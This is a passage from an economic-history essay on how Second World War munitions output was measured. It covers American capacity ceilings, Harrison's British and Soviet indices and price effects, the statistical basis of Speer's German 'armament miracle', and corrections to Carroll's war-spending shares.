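Figures for materials supported the dollar estimate. May reported in October that copper was 26 per cent short and aluminium 14 per cent short. If every part of the programme needed copper in proportion to its cost, there was enough copper for 74 per cent of the programme. Kuznets's $75 billion was 77 per cent of the programme's $97 billion. The match is partly luck, since manufacturers could sometimes use other metals, but the copper figure did not depend on a forecast of national income.

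The exact ceiling was less certain, because it was the forecast of output minus the civilian allowance, and both numbers were uncertain. If output in 1942 was 4 per cent above the forecast and none of the extra went to civilians, war production could be about 10 per cent above the ceiling, which is how far it actually exceeded it. Cutting the civilian allowance by 7 per cent would have had the same effect. May had warned in March that the forecasts might be too low, because the government generally paid more for a worker's output in a munitions plant than the same plant had earned per worker from civilian goods.

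The growth forecast was reasonable. It implied that national income would rise by 14 to 19 per cent between 1942 and 1943, and the series in Losman and colleagues shows real gross national product rising by 18 per cent. But the ceiling for 1943 rose from $60 billion to $75 billion between March and October. Under the February forecast, a $75 billion ceiling would have left civilians only about $40 billion, so it must have relied on more output, higher prices or a smaller civilian allowance.

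The allowance for civilians was partly a political choice. American consumption rose during the war, so the country never tested how little its civilians could live on. A government willing to impose more hardship could have produced more for the war with the same factories, at least until it ran out of copper or machine tools.

Actual output is better evidence for the 1942 ceiling than for the 1943 one. For most of 1942 the services were aiming well above $40 billion, yet production ended close to that figure. Their later targets are not a useful test. The Army achieved about the $31 billion to which it had cut its 1942 programme, but it made that cut on 12 November, when only seven weeks of the year were left.

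Before 1943 began, the government adopted a target for the year near the ceiling, so output may have stayed below $75 billion partly because nobody ordered much more. Gropman thinks American output could have been higher even at its peak. The government was also introducing the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated steel, copper and aluminium to the purchasing agencies for them to divide among their contractors. The plan may therefore have contributed to the growth in output in 1943 along with the lower target, although Nathan expected it to come too late to have much effect that year. The record is strong evidence that $97 billion was too high, but much weaker evidence that $75 billion was the most the country could have made.

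### Inputs and final assembly

An estimate of capacity can constrain a claim about how fast production can grow only if it covers inputs as well as final assembly. This applies to robots, which need motors and bearings, as well as to bombers. In October 1942 planners calculated that the aircraft facilities then being built could produce about 107,000 planes in 1943, and that additional facilities might add 5,000 more. The main limits were the capacity to make engines, propellers and aluminium parts, and supplies of machine tools, alloy steel and copper. A joint committee still recommended a goal of 125,000. The schedule for 1943 eventually fell to 86,000, though the planes were heavier.

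Explosives had a longer chain of inputs. In September 1941 the goal for TNT was 2.8 million pounds a day, but by March 1942 some estimates of the country's needs had reached 10 million. Making that much TNT required about 250 million gallons of the chemical toluene a year, and the United States was producing it at a rate of only 60 million. Officers expected the rate to reach about 175 million by early 1943, enough for only 70 per cent of the 10 million pounds a day even if TNT makers got all of it.

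A count of TNT factories would not have revealed this limit. Most of the extra toluene had to come from oil refineries, which produced it alongside gasoline. A transport shortage was making it harder to deliver gasoline to the eastern states, and if refineries could not get rid of their gasoline, they would have to make less of both. Walter Whitman, the Board's consultant on toluene, suggested that as a last resort they could pump the surplus gasoline into the ground.

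## Britain and the Soviet Union: building an index of munitions output

Goldsmith's table gives each country one rounded figure a year, so it can't show in which month output peaked or how much of the growth depends on the prices used. In 1989 Mark Harrison published quarterly figures for Britain and yearly ones for the Soviet Union, with the data behind them. The British figures show how to combine rifles, bombers and warships into one number, and the Soviet ones show how inaccurate that number can be if prices fall while output is rising.

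### From weapons to one number

A munitions index ideally values every weapon at a fixed price, but wartime Britain lacked the data to do this for everything.

The British government set up a Ministry of Production in early 1942, and Austin Robinson, a Cambridge economist, designed an index for it. *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison, 1989) states that the minister's weekly report had to be on his desk at nine on Monday morning, with figures up to midday on Saturday. Robinson therefore needed an index that his staff could calculate in minutes.

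Robinson used a different measure for each service. For the army, he took an existing index that combined guns, ammunition, small arms and armoured vehicles at fixed prices. For the air force, he took the total structure weight of finished aircraft. Warships were completed too irregularly for a weekly count, so for the navy he used the number of people who worked on its orders four and a half months earlier. That lag was half the time it typically took to build a ship. This measure assumes that output per shipyard worker never changed, so the index would have missed any improvement in shipbuilding methods. He then weighted each service by its share of munitions workers.

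Harrison extended the index back to the last quarter of 1939 and improved two of the measures. A Stirling bomber weighed eleven times as much as a Spitfire fighter but took only five times as many hours to build, so counting by weight exaggerates the work that went into bombers. He adjusted each aircraft type's weight for the labour it needed. He also replaced shipyard employment with the tonnage of warships completed. He still weighted the index by employment shares because the British government had never published a breakdown of its military spending by type of weapon.

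| | Weight, % | Oct–Dec 1939 | Jan–Mar 1941 | Jan–Mar 1942 | Jan–Mar 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army equipment (index) | 37.0 | 100 | 271 | 609 | 703 |
| Aircraft (weight adjusted for labour, index) | 39.5 | 314 | 694 | 1,001 | 1,919 |
| Warships completed, thousand tons | 23.4 | 25.7 | 107.5 | 68.0 | 167.0 |
| Total (Jan–Mar 1941 = 100) | | 37.1 | 100 | 155.1 | 241.8 |

The total for any quarter is:

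index = sum of [weight × (output in the quarter / output in the base quarter)]

In early 1944, output of army equipment was 2.59 times its level in the base quarter, aircraft 2.77 times and warships 1.55 times. Weighting these by 37.0, 39.5 and 23.4 and adding them gives an index of about 242.

The choice of weights hardly affects the British result. Harrison also calculated the index using employment shares from early 1944, and with either set of weights, output at the peak was 6.5 times its level in the last quarter of 1939. The table shows that over that period army equipment rose 7.0-fold, aircraft 6.1-fold and warships 6.5-fold, so any set of weights would give a result between 6.1 and 7.0.

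An unusual base quarter can distort the index more. The formula divides by output in the base quarter, so if the yards completed little warship tonnage in that quarter, every later ton counts for too much. Robinson had used the first quarter of 1942, when the yards completed less than half the warship tonnage of the quarter before. When Harrison put completed tonnage into the index with that base, the 1944 peak rose from 156 to 178.

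### What the quarterly figures show

| Jan–Mar 1941 = 100 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | – | – | 37 | – |
| 1940 | – | – | 86 | 92 | – |
| 1941 | 100 | 108 | 114 | 141 | 116 |
| 1942 | 155 | 199 | 201 | 210 | 191 |
| 1943 | 219 | 229 | 218 | 233 | 225 |
| 1944 | 242 | 235 | 203 | 199 | 220 |

Harrison's abstract describes a fourfold increase in munitions output in the first 18 months of the war, but his quarterly figures show a slower rise. In early 1941, about 18 months after the war began, output was 2.7 times its level in the last quarter of 1939. It did not pass four times that level until early 1942.

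British munitions output was highest in the first quarter of 1944 and had fallen 18 per cent by the last quarter, but the yearly averages put the peak in 1943 and show only a 2 per cent decline the following year. Output of army equipment was highest in the first quarter of 1943 and was 12 per cent lower by the end of that year, even though its yearly average rose by 3 per cent.

The quarterly figures also show how early British growth slowed. Output doubled about every 12 months from late 1939 to the spring of 1942, then grew by only 22 per cent over the next 21 months. At that rate, doubling would have taken about six years.

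More frequent data are not always better. Robinson's weekly index fell from 120 to 85 in the first week of August 1943 because workers were on holiday, then reached 144 a month later. Factories also tended to finish a lot of work in the last days of each month to meet monthly targets. Quarterly figures fluctuate too. The quarterly index rose by 28 per cent in the spring of 1942, and nearly half of the increase came from warships, whose output had been very low the quarter before.

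Harrison's index can't measure rearmament before the war because the army series begins only in September 1939. The aircraft series starts earlier and shows that output quadrupled between the first quarter of 1938 and the summer of 1939, before Britain declared war. By early 1944, aircraft output was six times its level at the end of 1939 and 27 times its level in early 1938.

### Two weapons and two sets of prices

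Soviet factories increased output of some weapons far more than others, while the prices of nearly all weapons fell. The choice of prices therefore matters more than it did in Britain, as an index of two weapons shows. The data come from Harrison's *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944* (1989). He valued all medium and heavy guns at the price of one common howitzer. The earliest prices are for 1941, but he thinks they had probably not changed much since 1940. His figure for guns made in 1940 is partly an estimate.

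| | 1940 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and heavy guns made | 7,183 | 56,100 | 7.8-fold |
| Rifles made | 1,461,000 | 2,450,000 | 1.7-fold |
| Price of a gun, roubles | 94,000 | 35,000 | down 63% |
| Price of a rifle, roubles | 163 | 100 | down 39% |
| Value of both at 1941 prices, million roubles | 913 | 5,673 | 6.2-fold |
| Value of both at 1944 prices, million roubles | 398 | 2,209 | 5.6-fold |
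| Value of both at each year's own prices, million roubles | 913 | 2,209 | 2.4-fold |

The factories made the same weapons in all three calculations. If p is a price and q a quantity, the growth figures are:

early-price growth = Σ(p1941 × q1944) / Σ(p1941 × q1940)

late-price growth = Σ(p1944 × q1944) / Σ(p1944 × q1940)

growth in spending = Σ(p1944 × q1944) / Σ(p1941 × q1940)

A Laspeyres index values output at early prices, and a Paasche index values it at late prices. Guns made up 74 per cent of the value of 1940 output at 1941 prices but 63 per cent at 1944 prices. Gun output grew faster than output of the other weapon, so early prices give more weight to the faster growth.

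As with American aircraft, an index based on early prices tends to show faster growth than one based on late prices, because making much more of a weapon usually lowers the cost of each one. Both indexes are valid. They differ in whether they value weapons at their cost before or after mass production.

Growth in spending reflects both the rise in output and the fall in prices, so using 2.4 as the growth in output would understate output growth by more than half.

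### The official Soviet series and Harrison's re-estimate

The only official Soviet index of munitions output appeared in 1965, in a multi-volume history of the war. It shows output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level. Harrison concluded that it was probably an index of spending at current prices.

He first compared it with counts of weapons. The official history also gave an index for each branch of the munitions industry, and these rose much less than the counts did. Between 1940 and 1944 the aircraft index rose 2.4-fold, while output of military aircraft rose fourfold. The tank index rose threefold, while the number of armoured vehicles rose more than tenfold. The index for guns and small arms only doubled, although output of heavy guns was more than six times as high in 1944 as in 1939. Shell output in 1943 was already nine times its 1940 level, while the ammunition index in 1944 was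 only about three times its 1940 level. Of the main weapons, only rifles had output that grew more slowly than their official index.

Harrison found a shift towards smaller, cheaper weapons only in aircraft, and it was too slight to explain much of such gaps. Quality generally improved, which should have raised the value of output further.

Harrison then found that the official total closely matched the defence ministry's spending on munitions. With 1944 set at 100, the official index is 56, 74 and 89 for 1941 to 1943, and spending is 55, 77 and 89. The match is poor for 1940, when the official index is 40 and spending is 33, and he could not explain why. It is therefore very likely, but not certain, that the official index measures this spending.

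His own index combines 15 series of weapon counts, valued at fixed prices, with naval spending adjusted for price changes. The following table sets output in 1940 at 100. The price index covers weapons for the army and air force.

| | Official index | Harrison, 1941 prices | Harrison, 1944 prices | Munitions prices (1941 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 100 | 100 | 100 | about 100 |
| 1941 | 140 | 159 | 152 | 100 |
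| 1942 | 186 | 317 | 292 | 77 |
| 1943 | 224 | 394 | 364 | 71 |
| 1944 | 251 | 435 | 400 | 69 |

Soviet output therefore rose 4.0-fold or 4.35-fold, depending on the prices used. Choosing early or late prices changes the result by about 9 per cent, but measuring spending instead of volume hides much of the growth.

The official index also gets the timing wrong. It shows output growing fastest in 1941, by 40 per cent, and then by 33 per cent in 1942. Harrison estimates that output nearly doubled in 1942, the year prices fell most. That is a doubling time of 12 or 13 months, compared with 29 months in the official figures. From 1942 to 1944, when prices were falling slowly, the two series grew at almost the same rate.

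Prices fell mainly because factories switched to mass production and needed less labour and material for each weapon. In March 1942 a deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan, also began pushing prices down after finding huge profit margins and several prices for identical products. The price of a T-34 tank halved from 269,500 roubles in 1941 to 135,000 in 1943. *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945* (Harrison 1990) cites a fall of 25 to 40 per cent in American military contract prices between January 1942 and August 1945, although weekly earnings in manufacturing rose by half. By August 1945, the same spending bought a third to two-thirds more weapons than in January 1942.

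Dividing spending by the price index gives a rough check on the Soviet re-estimate. Spending tripled between 1940 and 1944 while prices fell to 69 per cent of their earlier level, so the volume bought rose about 4.4-fold. Harrison treats this as an upper limit on output growth because it includes imported weapons and excludes naval ones, whose output fell. Both of his estimates are just below this limit.

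The check depends on the price index. *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison 1993) puts the fall in munitions prices by 1943 at roughly 40 per cent, instead of 29. That would raise the volume bought in 1943 from 3.8 times its 1940 level to about 4.5 times. In January 1945 a Soviet planner, B. Sukharevskii, warned his superior that spending figures did not show how far the economy had mobilized, partly because weapons had become cheaper.

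### How reliable are the counts?

The re-estimate depends on Soviet production counts, and in 1988 the historian B. V. Sokolov argued that factories had inflated them. Sokolov calculated Soviet weapons losses by adding production and imports, then subtracting the increase in stocks. The result was often two or three times German losses, even when the Soviet army was winning, which Sokolov found hard to believe.

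Harrison thought such losses were plausible because the army had used its tanks wastefully throughout the war. He also noted that military inspectors had worked in the arms factories since 1939, and that industry openly reported its failures. In December 1941, for example, reported aircraft output was only two-fifths of the target, and managers who were faking their returns would presumably have reported a higher figure.

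Secrecy was a bigger problem. In a note on *Soviet Munitions Output*, the web page for his data, Harrison says that nearly all the underlying figures were still state secrets when he did this work, and that his 1996 book *Accounting for War* has more reliable estimates. In the 1989 paper, he estimated or interpolated 24 of the 80 yearly figures behind the index. He had no separate figures for spending on guns and on ammunition, so he assumed that the army spent two roubles on guns for every three on ammunition. Other plausible splits change the index by up to 6 per cent in 1942 and by no more than 2 per cent in other years.

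The archives later showed that some of the counts were badly wrong. *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison 2000) gives 555,000 machine pistols for 1944, where the earlier paper had nearly 2 million, and 96,000 machine guns for 1940 instead of 195,000. Correcting both lowers growth in guns and small arms from 1940 to 1944 only from 6.5-fold to about 6.4-fold at 1941 prices, because the errors largely cancel out and artillery accounts for most of the value.

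Quarterly data, also from the archives, show that Soviet output was within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942. The yearly index puts 1942 at 73 per cent of 1944. Most of the growth happened during 1942, so averaging over the year makes Soviet mobilization look at least a year slower than it was.

Because growth rates depend so much on the starting level and the frequency of the data, Harrison fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's output up to its peak:

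y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output as a share of the measured peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling that output approaches, and a sets the timing. The value of b, which is negative, determines how steep the curve is, and therefore how quickly output doubles while it is still far below the ceiling. It was −1.80 for the United States (doubling in about 4.6 months), −1.32 for the Soviet Union (6.3 months), −1.01 for Britain in the Second World War (8.3 months) and −1.56 for Britain in the First (5.3 months), though the First World War figure rests on only five yearly observations. The percentage growth rate halves by the time output is halfway to the ceiling. Harrison did not think the differences between these four cases were great. The curve did not fit Germany properly.

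### Quality, product mix and repairs

Robinson knew that a higher total was not always an improvement, since factories could raise it by "producing more of things that were not wanted". If they switched from Stirlings to the newer Lancaster bomber, output might drop for a while even though the air force gained. An improved aircraft could also lower the index by being lighter. Landing craft were at most a quarter of the warship tonnage completed in 1942 but nearly half in 1944, and Harrison did not know whether a ton of landing craft took more or less work than a ton of battleship.

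He could not adjust either country's index for better weapons, so he describes both as lower bounds on growth. For example, a later version of the T-34 had a more powerful gun and cost about a fifth more in 1944, but his index values every medium tank at the price of the older model.

Quality could also get worse. In *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (2006), Markevich and Harrison found that Soviet arms factories had good reason to meet their output targets by cutting quality wherever the army was unlikely to notice. Each factory's quality-control department answered to the factory's director. In 1934 the managers of one aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor work and then, three days later, a bonus for meeting the previous year's target. The army's own inspectors limited the problem, but they often had to compromise because the army could not buy elsewhere. The evidence comes largely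 from disputes between factories and inspectors, so it probably exaggerates how common bad weapons were, and Soviet weapons had earned a good reputation by the end of the war. The evidence still weakens Harrison's earlier argument, because inspectors who could confirm that a tank existed could not always insist that it was well made.

Counts of finished weapons also leave out spare parts. A factory can raise its tank count by making whole tanks instead of spare engines and tracks, but the army may then have fewer tanks in working order. The Soviet analyst Vitalii Shlykov listed a lack of spare parts among the causes of the Red Army's excessive tank losses early in the war.

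The index also leaves out repairs, although they use skilled workers and machine tools that could otherwise make new weapons. The Soviet defence budget recorded repairs under "other" spending, and Harrison thinks they were probably the largest item there. In 1942 "other" spending was 6.1 billion roubles, compared with 36.2 billion for munitions. If most of it went on repairs, the repair work missing from the index was perhaps a tenth to a sixth as large as munitions production.

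Present-day Russian figures have the opposite fault, because they count repaired tanks as output. *Military Production in Russia Before and After the Start of the War* (Cooper, 2024) reports 1,530 tanks for 2023, up from about 425 in 2022 and 240 in 2021. This more than sixfold increase is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 2021 figure covers only new and modernized tanks, about 70 of them new, while the later figures also include old tanks that repair works took out of storage and refurbished. One Russian military specialist estimated that industry could make at most 500 to 600 new tanks a year, and Cooper doubts that it made that many. At least 930 of the tanks counted in 2023 were therefore probably old ones, and the supply of those depends on how many are left in storage.

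## Germany: how the starting month shaped the record of 1942 to 1944

Germany's official index of munitions output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while Allied aircraft were bombing its factories. Many observers credited Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, with an "armaments miracle". Economic historians have since argued that the index started from an unusually low point, and that much of the growth came from factories and methods Germany had been developing since the late 1930s.

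### The index and the case for a miracle

Rolf Wagenführ, who headed the industry department of a German economic research institute, prepared the statistics for Speer's planning office. His index valued most weapons at their 1943 prices but measured aircraft by weight. It set the average of January and February 1942 at 100.

Output rose in three steps. The index climbed from 97 in February 1942 to 155 in July, then hardly moved until October. It rose again to 216 in March 1943, but by December it was only slightly higher, at 222. It then climbed to its peak of 322 in July 1944. By January 1945 it had fallen to 227.

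Wagenführ also roughly estimated that the number of munitions workers grew by only 30 per cent while output tripled. Output per worker therefore seemed to have risen about 2.3-fold in two and a half years, and historians attributed this to Speer's reforms. Speer reduced the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, dropped polishing and varnishing that added nothing to a weapon's power, and made firms share their know-how through committees. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) summarizes this view before disputing it.

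In May 1942 the government also ordered a general change from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, the state pays a firm's costs plus a percentage as profit. At 5 per cent, a firm would earn 10,000 marks on a bomber that cost 200,000 marks to build, but only 7,500 if it cut the cost to 150,000. With a fixed price of 210,000 marks, the same saving would raise its profit from 10,000 to 60,000 marks.

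### Moving the base period

Speer's officials deliberately chose January and February 1942 as the base period for the index because output was low then, which would make later growth look larger. Budraß and colleagues take this from Wagenführ's post-war account. By March the index had already reached 129. Speer had been in office for only a few weeks, so his reforms can hardly explain such a large rise in one month, and recovery from a seasonal low is more likely.

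The following table keeps the peak of July 1944 and changes only the starting point.

| Base period | Index in base period | July 1944 as a multiple of base | Months from base to peak | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 (monthly average) | 98 | 3.3 | 36.5 | 21 |
| January–February 1942 | 100 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| March 1942 | 129 | 2.5 | 28 | 21 |
| July 1942 | 155 | 2.1 | 24 | 23 |
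| December 1942 | 181 | 1.8 | 19 | 23 |

If the count starts a few weeks later, output grows two and a half times instead of tripling. The official base also gives the shortest doubling time in the table, but even that, at 17.5 months, is slow compared with the 5.6 months American munitions output took to double in 1942. The end month matters too. A count ending in January 1944, after almost two years under Speer, shows growth of only 2.4-fold.

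Moving the base back to 1941 doesn't make the growth look smaller, because output was low throughout that year. The index leaves out the earlier figures needed to see that 1941 was unusual, but Goldsmith's table, described above, includes them. If his 1935–9 average is used for 1937, German output rose 2.5-fold in the three years to 1940, doubling about every 27 months. It did not grow in 1941. From 1941 to 1944 it rose 2.8-fold, doubling every 24 months. Growth under Speer was therefore only slightly faster than before the pause.

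From 1941 to 1944, Goldsmith's figures rise in almost exactly the same proportions as the yearly averages of the German index. Goldsmith probably relied on the same German records, so the figures do not independently support Wagenführ's.

Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the series for output and output per worker across the munitions industry and found no break in 1942. Output grew continuously except in 1941, when domestic production and productivity both fell. They call the armament miracle a statistical construct that Speer and his statisticians created by manipulation. On this reading, part of the growth after early 1942 was recovery from the 1941 decline.

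### Weapons from occupied countries and repair shops

The index also covered weapons made outside Germany. In occupied Poland, output for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944, and the aircraft maker Arado obtained parts and even complete aircraft from firms in Denmark, France and the Sudetenland. Including this output is reasonable for measuring how many weapons the German army received. But Wagenführ also divided the total by the number of workers inside Germany, so his productivity figure includes the output of workers abroad without counting those workers. He admitted that the figure might be too high for this reason.

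An invented example shows roughly how large the error could be. Suppose that occupied countries made 5 per cent of the output in early 1942 and 15 per cent in mid-1944. Output inside Germany would then have risen from 95 to 255, or 2.7-fold. With 30 per cent more workers, output per worker would have risen 2.1-fold instead of 2.3-fold. The correction matters, but only a much larger foreign share would remove most of the growth.

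Repaired aircraft also inflated the index, according to Budraß and colleagues, much as refurbished tanks inflate recent Russian figures. But the ministry's rapid statistical reports left out repairs in field workshops and had a separate rule for factory repairs that took under 1,000 hours, as Wagenführ explained in BIOS's *Interrogation of Dr. Rolf Wagenführ*, a British intelligence record from August 1945. By 1943 a new Ju 88 bomber took about 7,000 hours to build, so counting a 1,000-hour repair as a whole aircraft would overstate the work involved about sevenfold.

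### Evidence from seven aircraft firms

Budraß and colleagues used the yearly reports of a state-owned auditing company instead of the index. They studied seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry, which accounted for about 40 per cent of munitions output. Most of the firms built the Ju 88 or parts of it, under a programme the aviation ministry had set up in 1938.

The firms' published accounts hid much of their investment. The state let them write off new equipment far faster than it wore out, and they leased some plants that never appeared on their balance sheets. The three historians therefore corrected the published figures:

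adjusted plant = published value + (1 − r) × special write-off + leased plant

Here r is the normal yearly rate of depreciation. If a firm buys machines for 10 million marks, writes off 6 million under the special rules and depreciates the rest by 10 per cent, its accounts show only 3.6 million marks of machines. Adding back 90 per cent of the special write-off gives 9 million, which is closer to the value of the machines in the factory. For later years, the calculation depreciates the old write-offs again.

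| Average growth per year, % | Before 1941 | 1941 | After 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted plant and equipment | 18.3 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Blue-collar workers | 24.5 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Value added per worker | 14.5 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Value added is the value of a firm's output minus what it paid for materials and parts. By this measure, productivity rose by 59 per cent in the four years to 1941 and by 7 per cent in the next two, so most of the improvement came before Speer. The exact years vary from firm to firm.

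The early gains came mainly from learning. As a factory makes more of the same product, the labour needed for each unit falls, steeply at first and then more slowly. This pattern is called a learning curve. At three of the firms, the average Ju 88 took 100,000 working hours in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. The workers were often too new to have learned much, since about 40 per cent of the workforce at Junkers, the largest firm, was newly recruited each year. Managers did most of the learning, introducing assembly lines and improving the layout of the work.

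Aircraft firms had good reason to cut costs well before 1942, because the aviation ministry had switched to fixed-price contracts in the spring of 1937, five years before the general order. Junkers could keep its savings until the ministry next cut the price, which it did every six batches. The incentive was weaker than in the example above, because the ministry also limited profits, at first to 10 per cent of sales, and sometimes took money back afterwards.

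But the figure of 3.6 per cent a year after 1941 is probably much too low, because it measures value added at each year's prices, and aircraft prices were falling. Budraß and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that longer working hours offset at least part of the error. At Junkers, however, the cost of a Ju 88 fell by a third between the accounting years 1940/41 and 1942/43, while profit margins at five of the firms narrowed slightly, so prices must have fallen about as fast as costs. If prices at all seven firms fell by a third, the 7 per cent rise in productivity becomes about 60 per cent. The official Soviet index probably has the same fault.

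Measuring productivity in working hours avoids the problem of prices. Hours per aircraft fell from 15,317 in August 1941 to about 7,000 at Junkers by September 1943, a halving time of about 22 months, compared with about eight months before August 1941. The comparison is rough because the two figures don't cover the same set of firms. It supports the claim that productivity grew fastest before Speer, but not the impression that it had nearly stopped growing when he arrived.

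### Why the investment took so long to show

Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, built new series from neglected sources and found that investment boomed from 1936/7, mainly to expand the industrial base for war. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009), the later journal version of the audit study, found that investment in the aircraft industry was especially high early in the war. Yet munitions output did not peak until July 1944.

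A shortage of workers was one reason for the delay. By the late 1930s the aircraft firms had more plant than they could staff, and they began the war by hiring people to fill it. Meanwhile the army had drafted 5.6 million Germans by 1940 and 9.4 million by 1942, and munitions firms often could not find enough people for a second or third shift. A new machine hall running one shift adds to the capital stock at once, but it produces much less than it could until the firm finds more workers.

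Many of those workers were forced labourers. The Heinkel plant at Oranienburg employed 6,777 blue-collar workers in December 1940 and 11,799 in March 1943, although its capital stock was shrinking slightly. Russian and other foreign civilians accounted for most of the increase up to the summer of 1942. The firm then used prisoners from the nearby concentration camp to start running more than one shift. These prisoners made up 11 per cent of its workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944. Heinkel relied unusually heavily on camp prisoners, but foreign civilians made up more than a third of employees at Junkers by September 1943.

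Investment can also reduce output at first. Scherner and Streb suggest that the slump of 1941 was a short-term effect of giving workers more equipment and passing work to subcontractors. If they are right, the investment exaggerated Speer's record by lowering output just before he took office and raising it afterwards.

The dates of the Ju 88 programme fit this account. The aviation ministry chose the aircraft as one of its main weapons in May 1938, production began in 1939, and the factories had it running smoothly around the end of 1941, about 43 months after the decision. That is close to the 42 to 45 months from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft to the American munitions peak. German munitions output peaked in July 1944, 74 months after the Ju 88 decision, 58 after the outbreak of war and 29 after Speer's appointment. Only the last figure looks miraculous, and it leaves out the years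 in which firms built the plant and learned to use it.

The American lag from peak construction to peak munitions output was much shorter, at 15 to 18 months, perhaps largely because the new factories there could hire the unemployed.

### Whether Germany was lightly mobilized before 1942

The story of Speer's armaments miracle depended on a second belief, that Germany had hardly tried to mobilize its economy before him. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent a team of economists to find out what bombing had done to German industry. They noticed how few weapons Germany had made in the early years of the war and concluded that Hitler had deliberately limited production because he expected short wars. Two members of the team were Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1946 that Germany "made no serious attempt to exploit her war potential fully", and Burton Klein, who described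 a prosperous civilian economy.

The bombing survey's team got much of its evidence from Wagenführ, who had prepared Speer's statistics. Abelshauser (1999) describes how the team worked at Bad Nauheim from the files of the German statistical office, with Wagenführ interpreting them. Wagenführ later titled the part of his own book that covers 1939 to 1941 "peace-like war economy". *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016) still takes its German employment series for the war years from him, and its production indices up to 1944 from the bombing survey.

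The historian Richard Overy rejects the idea of a light mobilization in his chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020). He looks at resources instead of finished weapons. Military spending rose from 17 billion marks in the financial year 1938/9 to 38 billion the next year and 56 billion the year after. By May 1939, 28 per cent of manufacturing workers were already working on military orders, and two-thirds of industrial investment that year went to war-related projects. Consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, compared with 13 per cent in Britain. A munitions index leaves out nearly all of this, since it doesn't count a synthetic oil plant or an unfinished aircraft factory.

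Overy's figures show that Germany's war effort was large, although the survey's economists had inferred a small effort from its small output. Part of the money went to soldiers. Harrison calculates that Germany spent about as much on munitions as on military pay in 1940 and only 0.8 times as much in 1941, while Britain spent 4.1 and 3.4 times as much. A fast-growing army can therefore account for some of the rise in German spending without any increase in weapons, and spending on factories accounts for more of it.

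Scherner (2012), in *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'*, reports that most scholars no longer believe Germany planned a strategy of short wars. They still disagree about how well its economy was prepared for a long one, because the investment statistics are fragmentary.

### What remains of the case for Speer

Overy thinks Germany wasted resources before 1942, and that better organization explains much of the later growth. He blames the waste on poor planning and on armed services that preferred specialist producers and constant modifications over mass production. According to Overy, the historian Adam Tooze blames the low output on material shortages, and agrees with Budrass that Germany built up its war industry steadily from the late 1930s, with productivity rising from 1939 as firms learned. Overy replies that Germany had more steel, aluminium, coal and machine tools than Britain,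 yet Britain made more of almost every major class of weapon between 1939 and 1942.

Goldsmith's figures support a milder version of that reply. German output from 1940 to 1942 was $20.5 billion, British output $19 billion and Soviet output $25 billion, according to his figures. Britain outproduced Germany only in 1941 and 1942, by less than 10 per cent. But Germany had the larger economy, so even equal output suggests that it was getting less out of its resources or using more of them for soldiers and new factories.

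Aircraft production before 1944 is weak evidence of Speer's influence. Erhard Milch, who ran procurement at the aviation ministry, controlled it until March 1944, although Speer set the wider framework. Some of Speer's methods were also older than his ministry. The firms making the Ju 88 had already been sharing technical knowledge, and there is some evidence that his committees copied them. Planning also did not always improve after 1942. In mid-1943 the aviation ministry told Henschel, one of the most efficient Ju 88 makers, to prepare to build a different aircraft, then cancelled the order when the firm had almost finished converting its plant.

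Speer's best evidence from aircraft comes from the last rise in the index. Aircraft output by weight doubled between February and July 1944, and his ministry took direct control during those months. Starting in February makes the rise look larger, because the whole index had slipped from 242 in October 1943 to 231 that month. Counting aircraft instead of weighing them makes it look larger still. Monthly output rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September, but almost 2,900 of the September aircraft were fighters, which are much lighter than bombers.

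Tanks were more directly Speer's responsibility, and their output rose almost sixfold between January 1942 and December 1944. We can't tell from the aircraft audits how much of that increase was due to him. Scherner and Streb's revised series cover the whole munitions industry and show no break when he took over, which makes a sudden transformation unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Learning gains normally fade, the army kept drafting skilled men and the bombing got worse, so growth might have slowed sharply after 1942 under a less capable minister. The steady trend is consistent with reforms that did nothing or with reforms that offset those problems.

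## Four powers compared by the share of income spent on war

The war share includes German spending on soldiers and half-built factories, which a munitions index leaves out. It also puts large and small economies on the same scale, so it seems a natural way to find out which country made the greatest effort. In the 1988 article that reprints Goldsmith's table, however, Harrison showed that most of the gap the historian Berenice Carroll had found between Britain and the United States came from the way she calculated their shares. Her book *Design for Total War* (1968) had made Britain's effort look clearly greater, with Britain spending 64 per cent of its national income on the war by 1942 and the United States never spending more than 42 per cent.

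### Correcting Carroll's figures

Carroll divided British war spending by net national product at factor cost, but American war spending by gross national product at market prices. Net product is smaller than gross product because it subtracts the wear on buildings and machines. Factor cost is lower than market prices because it leaves out sales taxes and similar charges. In the wartime United States, the two differences together came to more than a fifth of gross product. American war spending equal to 42 per cent of the gross figure was therefore more than 52 per cent of the net figure (42 / 0.8 = 52.5). This correction alone removes nearly half of the gap.

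The British figure was also too high. Carroll's figure for military spending included repayments of pre-war defence loans, which transfer money but use no labour or steel. She also divided spending for a financial year by income for a calendar year. Britain's financial year ends in the spring, so when spending is rising, it includes more spending than the calendar year in which it began. Later researchers also revised the estimates of British national income, which made a large difference.

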